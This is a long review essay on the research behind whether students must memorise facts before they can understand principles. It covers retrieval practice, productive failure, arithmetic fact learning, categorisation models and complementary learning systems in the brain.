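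*Chicken, eggs, and Bloom's Taxonomy* therefore recommends that teachers mix fact questions with higher-order questions, even though its headline finding is that students can reach the top of the pyramid "without starting at the bottom". That is sensible if remembering and reasoning are both necessary and neither guarantees the other. Carpenter, Pan and Butler (2022), in *The Science of Effective Learning*, illustrate this with a ladder that has to reach the second storey of a building from ten feet away. Someone who has forgotten Pythagoras' theorem cannot use it to calculate the ladder's length, but even someone who remembers it perfectly may not notice that the ladder, wall and ground form a right-angled triangle.

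### Recalling premises and drawing conclusions

Deduction allows a stricter test because the experimenter can give learners exactly the facts required to reach a conclusion. In 2015 Randy Tran, Doug Rohrer and Hal Pashler reported that people who practised recalling a set of premises remembered them better than people who reread them, but were no better at drawing conclusions from them. This counts against the view that reasoning improves by itself once the facts are secure.

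Eglington and Kang (2018), in *Retrieval Practice Benefits Deductive Inference*, repeated one of these experiments and got the same result, with 42 per cent of inferences correct after recall and 41 per cent after rereading. They suspected that recall had not helped because people had seen the sentences one at a time. In their own experiments, people studied four sets of seven to nine related sentences, recalling two sets and rereading the other two, and took a test two days later. When each sentence appeared alone, recall again gave no advantage. When all the sentences in a set appeared together, people drew more correct conclusions after recall than after rereading, whether they recalled by filling in missing words or by writing down whatever they could remember. Eglington and Kang concluded that practice must let learners relate the sentences to one another.

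The delay before the test also matters. Nebel (2018), in *Retrieval Practice promotes Deductive Reasoning*, describes three experiments by Wissman, Zamary and Rawson in which students learned ten invented facts. For example, they learned that people called Loners stay away from any party of ten or more, and that Loners always wear purple shirts and nobody else does. The students then had to say whether anyone at a party of twelve might be wearing purple (the answer is no). In the first two experiments, recalling the facts was no better than rereading them. In the third, half the students went through the facts exactly four times, while the rest had five minutes to reread or recall them as often as they liked. Among the students limited to four rounds, recall made no difference to reasoning straight afterwards, but two days later those who had practised recall had a 19 per cent advantage over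 those who had reread.

Nebel thinks recall protected the facts from forgetting, which would fit the storage claim well, since people can't reason from a premise they have forgotten. But this explanation may not hold in general. *Long-term inference and memory following retrieval practice* (2019) also found that recall practice led to lasting improvements in inference, even though it did not appear to slow forgetting.

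Recall practice harms another kind of deduction. Mulligan, Buchin and Powers (2023), in *Transitive inference and the testing effect*, taught people an order through neighbouring pairs, such as A > B, B > C and C > D, and asked them to infer that B > D. People who had practised recalling the pairs did worse than people who had restudied them. Across these experiments and earlier ones by Picklesimer and colleagues, the deficit was 0.37 standard deviations. Two of the new experiments used Eglington and Kang's remedy of presenting the pairs together, but it did not work. One possible reason is that practice on separate pairs strengthens them as separate facts, whereas the inference is easiest for someone who has combined them into a single order, A, B, C, D.

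Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, pooled 192 results from 122 experiments with 10,382 participants. The experiments tested transfer, which means applying learning to a task that the learner has not practised. Recall practice improved transfer by an average of 0.40 standard deviations compared with restudying or another form of re-exposure to the material. That would put the average person who practised recall at about the 66th percentile of the comparison group.

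Transfer varied widely around this average. It was relatively strong for application and inference questions and for medical diagnosis. It was weak for material that people had read but not practised, and for facts with their parts rearranged. For example, people might practise recalling one part of a sentence, that Operation Overlord began with the invasion of Normandy, and then be asked for another part, that Eisenhower led it. Transfer was also more likely when the new question had the same answer as the practised one, when people had done well in practice, and when practice was more elaborate, for instance by including explanations. When none of these conditions held, estimates adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results often showed no transfer.

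Pan and Rickard's average is good evidence that recall often works better than rereading as a way to study. It is only indirect evidence about whether facts should be learned before principles, because both groups had already met the material and neither had to learn a principle before the facts. Most of the participants were university students, and only three of the 67 articles involved elementary schoolchildren.

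Facts may also help people reason by supplying counterexamples. A pupil who knows that every multiple of four is even may wonder whether every even number is a multiple of four. If she thinks of 6, she can see that the answer is no. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) hypothesises that the examples people know affect which possibilities they consider, and so which inferences they accept. This would further support the storage claim, but recalling 6 at the right moment matters more than having learned about it first.

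### Starting with the principle

George Katona, a Gestalt psychologist, compared memorising with understanding in *Organizing and Memorizing* (1940). He asked people to learn two rows of digits, with 2 9 3 3 3 6 4 0 4 3 4 7 above 5 8 1 2 1 5 1 9 2 2 2 6. One group memorised the digits in threes, as 293, 336 and so on. Another group looked for a principle. The lower row can be read as 5, 8, 12, 15, 19, 22 and 26, and the upper row continues with 29, 33, 36, 40, 43 and 47. The steps between these numbers alternate between three and four.

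At first the two groups did about equally well, with 33 per cent of the memorisers and 38 per cent of the others reproducing the series perfectly. Three weeks later, none of the memorisers could do so, but 23 per cent of those who had looked for the principle still could. The second group needed to remember only a starting number and a rule. Here knowing the pattern helped people remember the facts, the reverse of what one would expect if facts had to come first. But Katona had chosen digits that followed a rule, and the names of capital cities follow no comparable rule.

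Katona used card tricks to study transfer. In one, the performer puts the top card on the table, moves the next to the bottom of the pack, puts the next on the table, and so on until none are left. If eight cards are to come out alternately red and black, they must start in the order red, red, black, red, red, black, black, black. A learner can memorise this order, or can learn to work it out by noting when each position will come up. Someone who has only memorised it won't know how to arrange ten cards.

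Ernest Hilgard and two colleagues extended this work with high school students in 1953. Students who learned with understanding took longer than those who memorised and remembered the practised tricks no better the next day, but they did better on new ones. This fits Agarwal's pattern, since memorising helped people with what they had memorised but helped little with new problems.

### Starting with the problem

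Learners can also analyse particular cases before anyone explains the theory. Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford tried this with college students in *A Time for Telling* (1998). One group looked for patterns in simplified data from psychology experiments on memory, then heard a lecture on the theory. A second group summarised a text about the same experiments before the same lecture. A third analysed the data twice and had no lecture. Later, all three groups predicted the outcome of a new experiment. The students who had analysed the data and then heard the lecture made the best predictions.

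This result partly supports the claim that facts must come first, because the successful students met particulars before the theory. But the students who wrote summaries had also met particulars first, and it helped them less. Working out how the cases differed seems to have prepared the successful group. The third group's weaker predictions suggest that students who analysed the cases still needed someone to explain the theory.

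In Manu Kapur's similar approach, called productive failure, pupils attempt a problem before they are taught how to solve it. In his 2014 study, one group of ninth-grade pupils in India had to decide which of three footballers had been the most consistent scorer over twenty years. They tried averages, graphs and measures of their own before the teacher taught them the standard deviation. Another group learned the method first and then solved problems with it. The two groups were about equally good at calculating a standard deviation, but the pupils who had tried the problem first understood the concept better and were better at applying it to new kinds of problem.

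Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in a 2021 meta-analysis. Students who tried to solve problems before instruction did better than those taught first, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, and by more where the lessons followed Kapur's principles closely. Pupils in second to fifth grade, however, did better with instruction first. Sinha and Kapur's attempt to correct for publication bias raised the overall advantage to 0.87. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, so the uncorrected figure is probably safer.

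Researchers who favour explicit instruction object that searching for an unknown method takes up working memory that novices need for learning. Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark made this argument against lightly guided teaching in 2006. Sweller's undergraduates, for example, kept reaching the target number without noticing the rule. Critics also object that many experiments changed more than the order. In productive failure lessons, the teacher often compares the pupils' attempts with the standard solution, and this explanation might help whenever it came.

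In 2020, Greg Ashman, Slava Kalyuga and Sweller tested whether pupils learn more when the explanation comes first. They ran two randomised experiments on energy efficiency with Australian pupils in their fifth year of school. In the first, with 64 pupils, those given the explanation first did better on problems like the ones they had studied, but there was no difference on transfer problems. In the second, with 71 pupils and material with more interacting elements, those given the explanation first did better on both kinds of problem.

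These results are compatible with Kapur's, since his pupils were older and already knew about averages and graphs, so they had ideas to try on the problem. A younger child who knows none of the relevant ideas may only guess. If so, the value of starting with a problem depends partly on what pupils have already stored in memory, as the storage claim implies. But this disagreement does little to support rote learning, because neither side proposes that pupils should memorise material before they know what it means.

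### Repeating in order to understand

Some people who care about understanding do defend repetition. In the 1990s, researchers puzzled over what they called the paradox of the Chinese learner. Western observers thought that students in China and Hong Kong relied heavily on rote learning, which ought to produce poor understanding. Yet these students often did very well in international comparisons, and many reported in questionnaires that they studied for meaning.

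In 1996, Ference Marton, Gloria Dall'Alba and Tse Lai Kun reported on interviews with twenty teacher educators from mainland China, who distinguished mechanical memorising from memorising with understanding. Some described understanding a text first and then memorising it. Others described going over a text repeatedly in order to understand it, paying attention to something different each time. An observer who saw only a student reciting the same page repeatedly could easily mistake this for rote learning.

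For a 2000 study, Bo Dahlin and David Watkins interviewed secondary school pupils in Hong Kong. Pupils at a German-speaking international school tended to repeat material to check that they remembered it. Chinese pupils more often said that repetition could deepen their understanding, which they thought came slowly and with effort rather than as a sudden insight.

Some of the people in these studies therefore memorised material before they fully understood it, in line with the claim that memorising should come first. But they looked for meaning as they repeated it, so this was not rote learning. Interviews can show what people believe about their study habits, but not how much of the students' success came from repetition, since these students also differed from Western ones in their schools, teachers and the hours they worked.

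## Number facts and the understanding of arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good subject for testing the four claims, because its basic facts are few enough to list and researchers can ask a child how she reached each answer. William Brownell and Charlotte Chazal did this in a study published in 1935. Their third-grade pupils had already spent two years in classes that drilled the addition facts. Individual interviews showed that many of the children counted, guessed, or worked from a sum they knew instead of recalling the answer. For example, a child might get 6 + 7 by adding one to 6 + 6. After another month of drill the pupils were faster and more accurate, but most still used the same methods, and those who had counted before had largely learned to count faster.

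This shows that a teacher who hears quick, correct answers can't assume that the pupils have memorised them. A month is a short time, though, and drill might still lead to recall over a longer period.

Brownell did not conclude that schools should give up drill. *Arithmetic drills and review on a computer based teletype* quotes him as blaming many pupils' trouble with division on "inadequate mastery of the skills and basic facts needed". The article also reports the education researcher Guy Buswell's finding that 93 per cent of long-division errors in the fourth to sixth grades came from weak number facts, not from mistakes in the method. This gives the storage claim some support, although a pupil who worked out 7 × 8 slowly but correctly would also have avoided those errors.

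### How counting turns into recall

The psychologist Robert Siegler developed a detailed account of how children come to remember sums they once had to count. Researchers had believed that first- and second-graders always add by counting up from the larger number, so that 6 + 7 becomes "7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13". When Siegler asked children how they had solved each problem, they reported this method only 36 per cent of the time, and most used at least three methods. Their solution times supported these reports, since the size of the smaller number predicted the time well when a child reported counting up from the larger one, but poorly when the child reported another method.

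Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, describes a computer simulation of how children choose between methods. For each problem, the program stores links of varying strength to several possible answers, both right and wrong. It also keeps a record of how quick and accurate each method has been. Given 6 + 7, it works as follows:

1. The program chooses between counting from one, counting up from the larger number, and recall. It is more likely to choose a method that has worked well on this problem and on others.
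2. If it chooses recall, it draws one of the linked answers at random, with stronger links more likely to come up.
3. It gives that answer only if the link is stronger than a set threshold. Otherwise it goes back to the first step.
4. If it chooses counting, it counts, occasionally makes a mistake, and gives the result.
5. The link between 6 + 7 and the answer it gave becomes stronger, and the program updates its record of the method.

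Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and 6 + 7 starts with a link of strength 0.3 to 13 and links of 0.2 each to 12 and 14. No link is strong enough for the program to recall an answer, so it has to count. If most of its counts end at 13, the link to 13 will eventually pass 0.5. The program can then recall the answer, and it does so more and more often because recall is faster than counting. Siegler noted the irony that children who count more accurately stop needing to count sooner.

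In this model, the child comes to store a fact by using a procedure, so she can add before she knows the fact. The scaffolding is counting, which she stops doing once she has the fact, whereas under the removal claim she would drop the fact and keep something more general.

Children's mistakes fit this account. A child who works out 8 × 4 by repeated addition may add one four too few or too many, and get 28 or 36. Children make the same kinds of error when they recall products, and so do adults under time pressure. This would be expected if the remembered answers came from earlier calculations. Children who count accurately also tend to recall more sums correctly, though this may be because able children do better at both.

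But the fifth step doesn't require the child to have worked out the answer. A pupil who repeats "thirteen" after a teacher would strengthen the same link. The model therefore explains how children can learn facts without rote, but doesn't rule out learning them by rote. It also implies that the children who counted in Brownell and Chazal's study should eventually have switched to recall, if they counted correctly often enough.

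Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins also studied how children discover the quicker way of counting. They gave nine children aged four and five, none of whom had shown any knowledge of the method, seven problems a day for about thirty sessions. Seven of the nine discovered it. Sums such as 2 + 23 helped most, because they are very hard to do by counting from one but easy to do by starting at 23. Within two sessions of meeting such sums, the children's use of the new method rose from 15 to 65 per cent of the trials on which they counted. A child who starts at 23 relies on the fact that order makes no difference in addition, and can do so without having memorised the answer to 2 + 23. This is evidence, for one simple pattern, against the claim that memorising facts must come first, although the children had practised many sums before they discovered the method.

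Researchers disagree about whether people ever stop counting entirely. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) simulates adults who spent three weeks learning sums with letters, in which A + 3 makes D. In this model, counting gets faster with practice, and at the end of learning people still count on some problems and recall the answers to others. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, describe a change from counting to recall between those ages.

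### Whether concepts or procedures come first

Counting up is a procedure, a series of steps towards a goal. Researchers contrast procedures with concepts, the general principles that explain why the steps work. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, an American professional body, stated in 2014 that fluency with procedures "follows and builds on a foundation of conceptual understanding". This is nearly the opposite of the claim that memorising facts must come before understanding. *Not a One-Way Street* (Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star, 2015) reviewed the evidence and concluded that each kind of knowledge helps children to acquire the other.

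In one randomised experiment, reported in *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999) gave fourth- and fifth-graders problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The answer is 9, but many children add all four numbers and write 15, or add the first three and write 12. Of the 48 children in the main comparison, 17 had a short lesson on the concept, which explained that the two sides must come to the same amount but gave no method. Another 15 learned the method of adding the two numbers that don't appear on both sides. The other 16 had no lesson.

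Both lessons improved the children's answers to questions about equality and the equals sign. The reported statistics imply an advantage of about 0.7 standard deviations over the children without a lesson. The concept lesson also led children to use correct methods. Afterwards, 82 per cent of those who had received it did so on at least one problem, although the lesson had not taught them a method. All the children had seen and rated three correct and three incorrect methods before the lesson, so some may have recognised a correct method instead of inventing one.

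The two groups differed most on ten problems of unfamiliar kinds. The children who had learned the concept solved 5.9 on average and those who had learned the method solved 1.7, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. In four of the ten problems, no number appeared on both sides, so the taught method did not work on them.

Oddly, the children without a lesson solved 2.7 problems on average. This may be because Rittle-Johnson and Alibali gave a further pretest only to the children due for a lesson and excluded eleven who passed it, so the group without a lesson probably still included a few children who could already solve such problems.

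The experiment is good evidence that a concept can lead to a procedure, but weaker evidence for the reverse. Children who had learned the method also became better at telling correct methods from incorrect ones, but only because they now rated the method they had been taught highly. When Rittle-Johnson and Alibali left that method out, these children's scores fell.

Katherine Canobi's 2009 experiment, which Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe, shows more clearly when practice helps understanding. Primary school children worked on packets of problems for ten minutes on nine occasions. One group had sums ordered to illustrate a principle, with 6 + 3 followed by 3 + 6, for example. Another had the same sums in random order, and a third had problems unrelated to mathematics. The group with ordered sums improved in both skill and understanding, while the random-order group became only slightly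 more skilled and gained no understanding. Since both groups practised the same sums, the benefit must have come from the order, which made the pattern easier to notice.

Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star (2011), in *Relations Among Conceptual Knowledge, Procedural Knowledge, and Procedural Flexibility*, tested two samples of middle school pupils (228 and 304) before and after three days of lessons on equations. In the first sample, among pupils who began with equal understanding, those who were one standard deviation better at solving equations ended up about 0.3 standard deviations ahead in understanding. Among pupils who began equally good at solving equations, initial understanding predicted later skill just as strongly.

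These relations do not prove cause, since motivation, for example, could improve both. The results of such studies can also depend on the tests. In 2010 Schneider and Elsbeth Stern measured each kind of knowledge in four ways, and found that some pairs of measures supported the theory that concepts come first, some that procedures come first, some that each influences the other, and some that neither influences the other.

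Even if concepts and procedures help each other, one order of teaching might still work best. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found no study that compared teaching concepts first with teaching procedures first. In the closest experiment, sixth-graders learned about decimals either in lessons that alternated between concepts and procedures or with all the lessons on concepts first. Both groups understood the concepts equally well, but the group that alternated was better at the procedures.

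*Improving conceptual and procedural knowledge* reports a randomised experiment with 180 second-graders. Pupils who had two rounds of teaching on the concept retained both conceptual and procedural knowledge better than those who had one round on the concept and one on a procedure. This result does not suggest that procedures have to come first, and it is only indirect evidence about memorised facts, because a pupil can know a method for solving equations without remembering any particular sum.

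### When to practise for speed

A teacher who accepts that children need both understanding and quick recall must still decide when to teach each. *What the Science of Learning Teaches Us About Arithmetic Fluency* (McNeil, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments, brain-imaging research and studies that followed children over several years. Its definition of fluency includes noticing and using relationships between numbers as well as recalling facts such as 6 × 8 = 48.

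The Association for Psychological Science's *Science Explains How Children Best Learn Math* describes the teaching of number facts as a cycle. Children should first learn what numbers mean, for example that the last number in a count gives the size of the set. Teachers should then explain strategies, such as solving 9 + 5 by adding 10 and 5 and taking away one. Next, pupils should practise recall, with a time limit only after they are accurate, and then discuss and justify their methods. Schwartz (2026), in *4 Research-Backed Tips for Mastering Math Facts*, adds that practice should last two to ten minutes, several times a week, and cover only three or four new facts at a time.

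Siegler's model provides a reason for waiting until pupils are accurate before hurrying them. A child who is still counting is likely to make more mistakes when hurried, and each wrong answer she gives strengthens the link between the problem and that answer.

Timed practice is the most disputed part of this advice. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics says timed tests can harm pupils and schools should avoid them. Schwartz reports that no conclusive research shows timed tests cause anxiety about mathematics. Schwartz also reports that McNeil and colleagues cite several studies in which time pressure improved speed and accuracy. Those studies support timed practice, but they don't establish that every other step must come before it. McNeil herself opposes high-stakes timed tests.

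In a commentary, the developmental psychologist Melissa Libertus found the review's argument convincing. She suggested more research on digital tools that adapt practice to each child, and on how parents' anxiety about mathematics affects their children's skills.

According to the review, quick recall helps because it leaves more working memory for harder problems. Fluent children do better later in algebra, word problems and fractions, and fluency is associated with more education and higher income. But these associations could partly reflect general ability or family background.

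There is also evidence against a strict version of the storage claim. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* reviews research in which people show large gaps between almost any two arithmetical abilities, including recall of facts and reasoning. The gaps occur in both directions, so some people reason well about arithmetic but recall its facts poorly. They may still need a few facts, since nobody can get 6 + 7 from 6 + 6 without knowing or working out 6 + 6. Understanding therefore probably doesn't depend on remembering most facts, though stored facts plausibly make reasoning quicker and more reliable.

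### Children who calculate in markets

Some children learn to calculate quickly without much help from school. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school (*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, 2025). They compared some of them with 471 schoolchildren who had no experience of selling.

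In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities from child vendors, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. They paid with a 200-rupee note, so the child had to work out 16 + 21 = 37 and then 163 in change. Between 95 and 98 per cent of the children got such transactions right by their second attempt, mostly in their heads. But only 32 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test. Pupils learn to do this in the fourth grade, and 87 per cent of the children had stayed in school through that grade.

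About half of them solved invented transactions with unfamiliar goods and prices, so the children had not simply memorised prices. In Delhi, many described breaking a calculation into easier parts, such as working out 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 + 43. These children were using the distributive law at work, whether or not they could have stated it.

Schoolchildren in Delhi had the opposite difficulty. On the school test, 56 per cent of them could do the division, compared with 15 per cent of the working children. But when they played shopkeeper in a pretend market, they got only 51 to 69 per cent of the transactions right, even with pen and paper and no time limit. On a word problem about a boy buying two vegetables, done without paper, 36 per cent of the working children and 1 per cent of the schoolchildren were right at the first attempt.

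Some of this gap is due to the ban on paper. With paper and unlimited time, the schoolchildren solved 96 per cent of the invented transactions, more than the working children's 76 per cent. But their methods were very slow. To multiply 24 by 8, some wrote down eight 24s and added them, or even made tally marks and counted them.

Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Paying for correct answers made no detectable difference to either group, and encouragement made the working children less stressed but no better at abstract subtraction. But the studies didn't randomly assign children to markets or schools, and in one the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of market work.

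Differences among the working children suggest that they learned separate skills at school and at the market. Those still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the word problem about the market. Written methods of calculation rest on the same structure of tens and ones that the children used at their stalls, but reminding them of a market setting or suggesting that they round the numbers did not improve their answers to abstract problems. So a child can use a pattern skilfully in one setting and fail to apply it in another, much like Willingham's student with her examples of conditioning.

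## How categories are formed from remembered examples

Most people can recognise a dog of a breed they have never seen, although nobody has taught them a rule for telling dogs from other animals. They have formed a general idea of a dog from the particular dogs they have met. Psychologists disagree about whether that idea exists separately from the remembered dogs. In prototype theories, the mind averages the examples it meets into a typical case and compares new things with that average, whereas in exemplar theories it compares new things directly with the remembered examples.

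The disagreement matters for the removal claim because a person who forgot every dog they had seen could still recognise the next one if they had already formed an average of those dogs, but not if they relied on remembering them.

### Averages and stored examples

Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the classic experimental evidence for prototypes in 1968. They made patterns of dots, then distorted each pattern several times by moving its dots at random. People learned to sort the distortions into groups without ever seeing the original patterns. Later they classified the originals about as well as the distortions they had studied, and better than new distortions. They seemed to have worked out the average of each group while learning the examples.

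Exemplar theories can explain the same result without an average. In Robert Nosofsky's theory, as *The generalized context model* (2012) explains, people store individual examples and classify new things by their similarity to these. The theory starts from distance, meaning how different two things seem, and converts it into similarity:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

Identical things have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The number c sets how steeply it falls. The probability that someone puts a new thing in category A is A's share of the total:

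P(A) = (summed similarity to the A-examples) / (summed similarity to all examples)

Suppose that c = 1 and that a new animal is at distances 1 and 2 from two remembered dogs and at distance 3 from a remembered cat. Its total similarity to the dogs is 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503, and its similarity to the cat is 0.050. The probability of calling it a dog is 0.503 / 0.553, or about 0.91. The model classifies the animal by comparing it with these remembered examples, without any information about dogs in general. Machine-learning researchers use a closely related method called nearest-neighbour learning.

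The same formula can account for Posner and Keele's finding. As Nosofsky and Johansen point out, a prototype resembles many of the studied examples, while a studied example may closely resemble only itself. Suppose someone studies the strings XBCD, AXCD, ABXD and ABCX, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. Each studied string is one letter away from the prototype, ABCD, and two letters away from the other three. With c = 1, the summed similarity of ABCD is 4 × 0.368 = 1.47. For a studied string the sum is 1 + 3 × 0.135 = 1.41, where the 1 is its similarity to itself, so the unseen prototype fits the category slightly better.

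A memory of this kind can also produce a typical case. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) describes a simulation in which every experience leaves its own trace. The name of a category activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the name. Their combined content resembles an average example of the category, which exists only during recall.

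Simultaneous recall also answers the objection that comparing a new object with remembered examples would be too slow. *Categorization*, a 2016 review of research on animals, illustrates the objection with a vervet monkey that has "a slide carousel of eagles" in its head. The monkey compares an approaching bird with one remembered eagle after another until the bird catches it. A brain that consulted all its memories at once would avoid this delay.

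People can also classify things by a rule, such as "birds have feathers". *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* concludes that the evidence doesn't favour either theory exclusively, since people use rules when items are easy to confuse and remembered examples when items are distinct. In 2002 Mark Johansen and Thomas Palmeri found that people began with simple, imperfect rules and relied more on remembered examples with practice, which is the opposite of the order claimed by those who say memorising facts must come first.

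### People who memorise and people who look for rules

Learners also differ in which method they prefer. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014) separated learners by preference with a task in which people predict one quantity from another. Herzog and Goldwater (2025) repeated the task in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*. Their participants predicted how much of a fictional element called Beros an organism from Mars would release after absorbing a given amount of another, Zebon.

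The correct answers form a V, lowest at 100 units of Zebon and rising by about 2.2 for each unit above or below that. During 200 training trials, people saw only amounts between 80 and 120, where the correct answer never went much above 51. Then they had to give answers for amounts as low as 50 and as high as 150.

For 150 units the rule gives about 120. Some of McDaniel and colleagues' participants continued the V this way. Others kept their answers within the range they had already seen, so their predictions stayed roughly flat as the amounts became more extreme. Someone answering by similarity to stored cases would do the same, because none of those cases had an answer above 51. Both groups did well on new amounts between 80 and 120, so a test limited to that range would not have shown the difference.

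The people who had continued the V were also better at applying an abstract category to new material in a later task. In university biology and chemistry courses, according to Herzog and Goldwater, the two groups did equally well on exam questions about material they had already seen, but the rule learners did better when they had to apply it to something new. In a biology example from *Individual Differences in Student Learning* (2025), one student memorises that red blood cells deliver oxygen and nerve cells transmit signals, while another grasps the principle that the form of a part suits its function. But researchers did not assign students to either approach, so the rule learners may have differed in other ways.

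Working memory may partly explain why some people learn the rule. McDaniel and colleagues found that people with more working memory were more likely to learn it, perhaps because they could compare several trials at once. Herzog and Goldwater gave 96 people five tests of strategy and three of working memory. People who used rules on one strategy test tended to use them on others, but the strongest correlation between any two of these tests was only 0.40, so the tendency was not a fixed trait. People's overall tendency to use rules was also almost unrelated to their working memory, with a correlation of 0.03.

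A person who seems to prefer memorising may have failed to find the rule. In one test, people learned which invented words, such as "lonsink", named animals and which named plants. Words ending in *k* were animals and words ending in *t* were plants. Only 20 of 80 people reliably classified new words by the last letter. But when Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 participants about their approach, 31 said they had tried to find a rule, and only 12 of those had found one. Some said they had then resorted to memorising the words, which for them replaced finding the pattern rather than leading to it.

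Extrapolation tests can also miss a rule that someone has learned. Of the 28 rule learners in the Mars task, 12 had learned a repeating wave that fitted the training cases as well as the V did. In *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, Said and Fischer similarly criticise judging people by how accurately they extrapolate.

Herzog and Goldwater also tested a pattern that cannot replace the facts. Two foods that each caused an allergic reaction caused none when eaten together, and two that were harmless alone caused a reaction together. Someone who has discovered this pattern must still remember the effects of bananas and avocado separately to predict what they will do together. With the invented words, anyone who knows the rule can forget every word in the training list. Whether a learner can forget the facts therefore depends partly on whether applying the rule requires them.

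### Fast and slow learning in the brain

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argue that mammals use one brain system to remember particular examples and another to learn what they have in common. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, quickly records particular experiences. The neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's outer layer, changes its connections only slightly with each experience and gradually learns the structure that many experiences share. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences, a process called replay, which gives the neocortex more chances to learn from them.

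In two studies of rats, damage to the hippocampal system within a day of an experience left the animals performing at chance. The same damage some time later did much less harm, so something about the memory had changed in between. There is also direct evidence of replay. Hippocampal cells that were active together while a rat explored were active together again when it slept afterwards, but not when it had slept beforehand. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that this activity then revives matching patterns in the neocortex.

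McClelland and colleagues used an artificial neural network to explain why a brain would need both systems. David Rumelhart had designed the network to learn facts about living things, for example that a robin is a bird and can fly. They trained it by going through all the facts 500 times, adjusting it slightly after each fact. By the end, its internal patterns for the robin and the canary were similar, as were those for the oak and the pine. When the network learned that a sparrow was a bird, it also gave correct answers about other properties the sparrow shares with birds, without any training on them.

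The network learned broad distinctions before narrow ones. After 200 rounds it separated plants from animals, but it still grouped the pine with the daisy. Adjustments that suit many examples add up, while the other examples tend to partly cancel an adjustment that suits only one. McClelland and colleagues compare this with Frank Keil's finding that young children distinguish only a few broad kinds of thing and make finer distinctions as they get older. If children learn the same way, they need many examples, but they can learn the general pattern before they master the details of each.

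McClelland and colleagues taught the network about penguins, which are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they repeated the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. The penguin and the robin share many connections, so an adjustment that improves the answer for one also changes the answer for the other. The training material included no robins to correct these errors. When McClelland and colleagues mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned about penguins more slowly but forgot almost nothing.

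Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found a more extreme case in 1989. In experiments, people learn pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel, then a second list that pairs the same first words with different partners, such as locomotive–banana. After learning the second list, they can still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost all of the first list before it got any answer on the second list right.

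On this theory, the hippocampus solves the problem by storing facts about the penguin at once, so that the neocortex can learn them gradually, mixed with facts about other birds. Memories of single examples then contribute to the general category. But Rumelhart's network formed its categories without a separate store, because it was trained on every example repeatedly. A separate store is most useful when an experience happens only once or twice.

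*Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* (2023) calls what the fast system does "rote learning". This is a looser sense than the one in the argument about schools, where the term implies drill without understanding. The hippocampus can record a conversation that someone heard only once and understood perfectly.

### How much the slow system should learn

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that too much replay can make a learner worse at dealing with new cases, whereas McClelland and colleagues' theory seems to imply that more replay is better. In their model, a "notebook", which stands for the hippocampus, immediately stores examples from the environment and replays them to a "student", which stands for the neocortex. The student adjusts its connections to reduce its errors.

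When the environment was perfectly predictable, replay made the student better at both recalling old examples and predicting new ones. When the examples contained random noise, the student's predictions improved at first and then got worse because it had begun to learn the noise too, a problem called overfitting. In a very unpredictable environment, any replay could do harm. The notebook recalled its examples accurately from the start but was poor at predicting new ones.

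Sun and colleagues propose that the brain transfers a memory to the neocortex only as far as this improves prediction. In their example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that birds can catch fish and that fresh strawberries taste sweet. It shouldn't learn that her father's shirt matched the strawberries, though her hippocampus may keep this as part of her memory of the day. This is a limited version of the removal claim, since the neocortex leaves out incidental details but the brain as a whole can keep them.

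Arbitrary facts are not necessarily among those details. Nothing about Paris explains why it should be the capital of France, but it will still be the capital the next time someone asks. Sun and colleagues therefore expect the neocortex to learn such facts completely.

The theory also implies that frequent misinformation should leave a weaker trace in the neocortex than a rare remark from a reliable source, unless the brain uses repetition as a rough sign of reliability. A brain could decide when to stop replaying memories by setting some aside and testing its predictions on them, but Sun and colleagues doubt that real brains do this. Researchers also cannot yet measure how predictable most real experiences are. The simulations show convincingly that too much replay can harm a learner, but the idea that the brain limits replay for this reason is still a hypothesis.

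### General knowledge without remembered events

*Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) described three patients who acquired general knowledge despite early damage to the hippocampus. One was injured at birth, another by the age of four and the third at nine. All had profound amnesia for everyday events, yet they attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. These findings do not fit the view that general knowledge grows out of records in the hippocampus, which predicts that children who lose much of it early will struggle to learn about the world.

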